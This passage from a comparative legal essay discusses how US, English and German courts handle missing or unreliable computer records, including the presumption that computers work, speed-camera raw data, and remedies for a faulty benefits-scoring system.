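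*Trongone* does not, however, establish that silence alone is always enough, because the existing record contradicted the IRS's reason. The judges also said that an agency will not always need 900 pages. They did not give Trongone an award, and the IRS may refuse her again if it can support its reasons.

### When a judge may assume the worst

An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have harmed the party that should have produced it. *Trongone* comes close to this without requiring proof that anyone hid or destroyed a document.

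Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the usual American rule on lost electronic evidence, applies if a party should have kept data for a lawsuit it could foresee, did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and cannot replace them. The judge may presume that the lost data were unfavourable to that party only if it intended to deprive the other side of them. If the party was careless, the judge can order only what is necessary to cure the harm to the other side.

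If an American office deleted the driver's log on its normal schedule, before anyone had complained, this rule would not help the client. It might help if his lawyer had already threatened in writing to sue and a manager had deliberately let the deletion go ahead. A lawyer should therefore ask the office in writing to preserve the log as soon as the client brings in the refusal letter.

English judges have more freedom. In *R (Das) v Home Secretary* (2014), which concerned the immigration detention of a woman with a mental illness, the Court of Appeal warned that a minister who files no witness statement explaining a decision runs a substantial risk that the judge will draw adverse inferences. Judges do not have to draw them, and would be much more willing to do so if the Home Office chose not to call the caseworker than if the caseworker had died.

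A false entry can damage the office more than a missing one. If the lawyer proves that the software had changed but was still labelled version 3.2, the judge may doubt the office's other records too. Deliberate falsification can also be a crime. The UK's Freedom of Information Act makes it an offence to alter or destroy a record to keep it from someone who has requested it and is entitled to it.

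### Supplying the reasons later

An office that recorded no reason, or a poor one, will want to give a better one in court. The *Chenery* rule prevents an American agency from defending a decision on new grounds, but the agency can still explain its original grounds or make a new decision.

The Supreme Court enforced this distinction in *Department of Homeland Security v Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had decided to end a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the United States as children. Nine months later, after a judge asked for a fuller explanation, a new secretary wrote a memo. She chose to defend the original decision instead of making a new one, but her reasons had little to do with the original ones. The court refused to consider them.

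English law makes a similar distinction. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a family who had left Greece asked the council for housing and said that relatives had harassed them there. The council wrote that it was refusing them because it was not satisfied that the harassment had happened. In court, the responsible official said that he would have refused them even if it had. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its original reason, although it accepted that later evidence can sometimes clarify a reason already given.

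Suppose the caseworker had entered only "undeclared income". She could probably explain later that she meant the two March deposits, especially if a log showed she had opened the bank statements. If she said she had also read the employer's letter and disbelieved it, that would be a new reason, and a judge should be much more sceptical.

### The English presumption that computers work

The driver would be worse off if an English authority prosecuted him for fraud, because criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not.

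In criminal cases until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997. The Post Office had complained that prosecutions could fail on technical requirements, and the Law Society Gazette wrote that the Post Office "got its way".

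The courts then fell back on an older presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order" (quoted in Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*). The Law Commission had relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Horizon's bugs did not fit this description, because the shortfalls they caused could look like missing cash. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption was always questionable because the commission's conclusions were wrong.

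The presumption is easy to rebut in theory, but a defendant may need the supplier's error reports to do so. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Baroness Kidron asking in the House of Lords how people could make their case without proper access to the system.

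The main argument for keeping the presumption is that computers produce evidence in a large share of criminal cases, and trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. The ministry therefore suggested that any reform should cover only evidence that software generates, such as the results of automated fraud detection, and not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Such a reform would probably cover the driver's score.

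The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* also blames the Post Office convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption could not stop parties from misleading a court. That is true, but a prosecutor who had to prove that the software was reliable would at least need to ask the supplier about known faults.

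*PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposed three levels of scrutiny based on the system's complexity, with the burden on the prosecution. This seems better than restoring section 69, which applied the same test to a simple till and a national accounting network.

Reform has been slow. The ministry stopped taking evidence in April 2025, and in September 2026 it was still promising a summary of the responses on its website. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. If someone reasonably challenged computer evidence, the court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable before admitting it. She withdrew the amendment after ministers engaged with her concerns. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot told the House that the minister, whom he had met, seemed determined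 to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

Those rules may not be enough on their own. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) record its view in June that the rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter of common law. The computer presumption is also common law, so abolishing it may need an Act of Parliament, though the committee could probably require prosecutors to disclose known faults early. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which members approved at the same meeting, left the rules on expert and hearsay evidence unchanged.

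American rule-makers are also still studying the question. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now on a proposed rule about machine-generated evidence.

Judicial review is a civil procedure, so the criminal presumption matters less there. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that Parliament repealed the civil equivalent of section 69 in 1995 and put no presumption in its place. A judge reviewing the driver's refusal could therefore weigh the office's computer records like any other evidence, but might well accept them if there were no signs of a fault.

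### German speed cameras that kept no raw data

Some German speed cameras calculate a car's speed and then discard the raw measurement data. VerfGH NRW (2025), the constitutional court of North Rhine-Westphalia, considered a complaint from a driver caught by one of these cameras. He did not deny driving the car, but said his private expert could not check the measurement without the data.

In July 2019, Saarland's constitutional court ruled in favour of a driver in this position. According to a complainant's summary in another case, VerfGH NRW (2025), the Saarland court reasoned that the right to an effective defence includes being able to check the raw data, and that courts may not use the measurement if there are none. The court objected to convicting someone on the basis of a technical process that nobody could check afterwards, so it did not have to find that the camera was wrong. If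 only the final number is kept, an expert cannot retest a speed reading the way a laboratory can retest a stored blood sample.

The Federal Constitutional Court has been less demanding. German courts treat approved speed cameras as a "standardised measurement procedure", which lets a judge rely on the result unless there are specific signs of error. In November 2020 the court accepted this approach but held that drivers must be able to look for such signs. According to PTB, the national metrology institute, authorities must release existing data that are recognisably relevant to the alleged offence. AG Würzburg (2022) noted that the ruling went against decisions by many higher regional courts.

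The ruling concerned data that existed. In June 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023) declined to hear a complaint about data that a camera had never stored, because the driver had not adequately explained how the lack of this data violated his right to a fair trial. VerfGH NRW (2023) cited the decision when it turned down another driver, who had not shown that a fair trial requires the state to keep or create possible evidence. Equality between the two sides is a weak argument for such a duty, because the authority does not have the raw data either.

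The 2023 decision did not strictly rule out a duty to store data, but it let courts keep using these cameras. A Bavarian court ruled that convicting a driver was fair even though the raw data had been deleted (Gesetze Bayern, 2023).

The Federal Administrative Court applied similar reasoning to an order requiring a vehicle's owner to log who drove it. According to Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Straßenverkehrsrecht* (2023), the court ruled that authorities and courts have only a limited duty to investigate a standardised measurement, and that an owner who disputes it has to take steps of their own. This case is closer to the driver's benefits case than a speeding fine is, because it concerned an administrative order.

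Under the federal approach, a driver can demand the data if the camera stored them but has no equivalent remedy if it did not. An authority that wants fewer challenges therefore has a reason to buy cameras that store less. The Saarland rule removes this incentive but makes courts throw out measurements that are probably correct.

The federal approach is defensible for speed cameras, because an independent institute tests each model and speed is a simple physical quantity. A benefits office's risk score usually has no such guarantee, so a court that trusted it in the same way would be assuming testing that nobody had done. The Saarland approach therefore suits benefits software better, at least until someone independent has tested the software for the kind of claim in dispute.

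### Completing the record, reopening decisions and stopping the system

If the missing material exists, a judge can order the public body to produce it. OLG Bremen describes a speeding case that a local court sent back to the authority for more information, including the operating manual, the officer's training record and the version of the software that evaluated the measurement. The local court did not require the authority to provide data from the whole series of measurements. An authority can comply with a specific list like this more quickly than with a general order to disclose everything.

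If the material does not exist, the judge may send the decision back, as in *Trongone*. American courts sometimes leave a faulty decision in force while the agency reconsiders. Under *Allied-Signal v Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the appeals court in Washington weighs the seriousness of the fault against the disruption that setting the decision aside would cause. Leaving a decision in force makes sense for a safety rule that hundreds of companies already follow, but much less sense for one refused benefit claim, where the delay mainly hurts the claimant.

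An English judge can quash the refusal, but since 2015 judges have normally had to deny a remedy if it is highly likely that the result would have been substantially the same without the error. A good log could help the office meet that test. If it showed that the deposits were far larger than the driver's fuel costs, the judge might conclude that reading the letter would have changed nothing. Without a log, the office would have much less evidence for that argument.

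The most drastic remedy is to stop the system. This is easiest to justify when the fault will affect every new decision, such as when the software keeps no usable log. Since 2022, English judges have been able to delay the effect of a quashing order, which helps if an immediate stop would hold up payments. A judge could quash the software's approval with effect from a month later, giving the office time to start logging or arrange manual decisions.

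In *Trump v CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. It left open whether a court can set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. A lawyer who wants to protect all the office's claimants would be safer bringing a class action.

### How good records limit the number of cases to reopen

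An order that quashes the driver's refusal settles only his claim. If the judge also declares that the office acted unlawfully by continuing to use the scores after the week 5 alert, the office has to work out who else this affects.

Caseworkers refused 1,080 of the 4,500 claims scored between the alert and the suspension, about 180 more than normal. The office has to reopen all 1,080 to find the extra refusals. If nothing else changed, about one in six of them should be a refusal that would not normally have happened.

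The order would cover a different number of claims on other grounds. If the judge finds that the contractor's unapproved change in week 3 made the later scores unlawful, the order has to cover claims from that week onward. If the office has no reliable version records and no record of when it made its decisions, it cannot exclude any of the 12,000 claims from the order.

| What the office can establish | Claims in doubt | Refusals to reopen | Staff time at half an hour each |
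|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is confined to claims decided after the alert | 4,500 | 1,080 | 540 hours |
| The fault began with the contractor's change in week 3 | 9,000 | 2,040 | 1,020 hours |
| Neither when the fault began nor which claims it affected | 12,000 | 2,640 | 1,320 hours |

Detailed decision logs could reduce the work further. Suppose a recheck shows that the software wrongly scored only claims with irregular deposits, and irregular deposits are logged as the main factor in 270 of the 1,080 refusals. The office could start with those 270, which would take 135 hours, and check a random sample of the other 810 before deciding not to review the rest.

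Accurate records can also extend the remedy to more people. If a digest shows that the contractor's change dates from week 3, there are 960 refusals to add to the 1,080 that followed the alert. The office may not welcome this, but the additional people have as strong a claim as the driver.

Without usable records, the judge has to decide who has the burden of proof. The office could ask each of the 2,640 people to prove that the fault had affected them, which almost none could do. It would be fairer to make the office justify each refusal again from the evidence. Michigan's unemployment agency took a similar approach to its fraud findings based on averaged wages.

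Most of these people will not know that software scored their claims, and many will have missed the deadline to sue. The order should therefore require the office to write to them and reopen their claims without waiting for them to ask.
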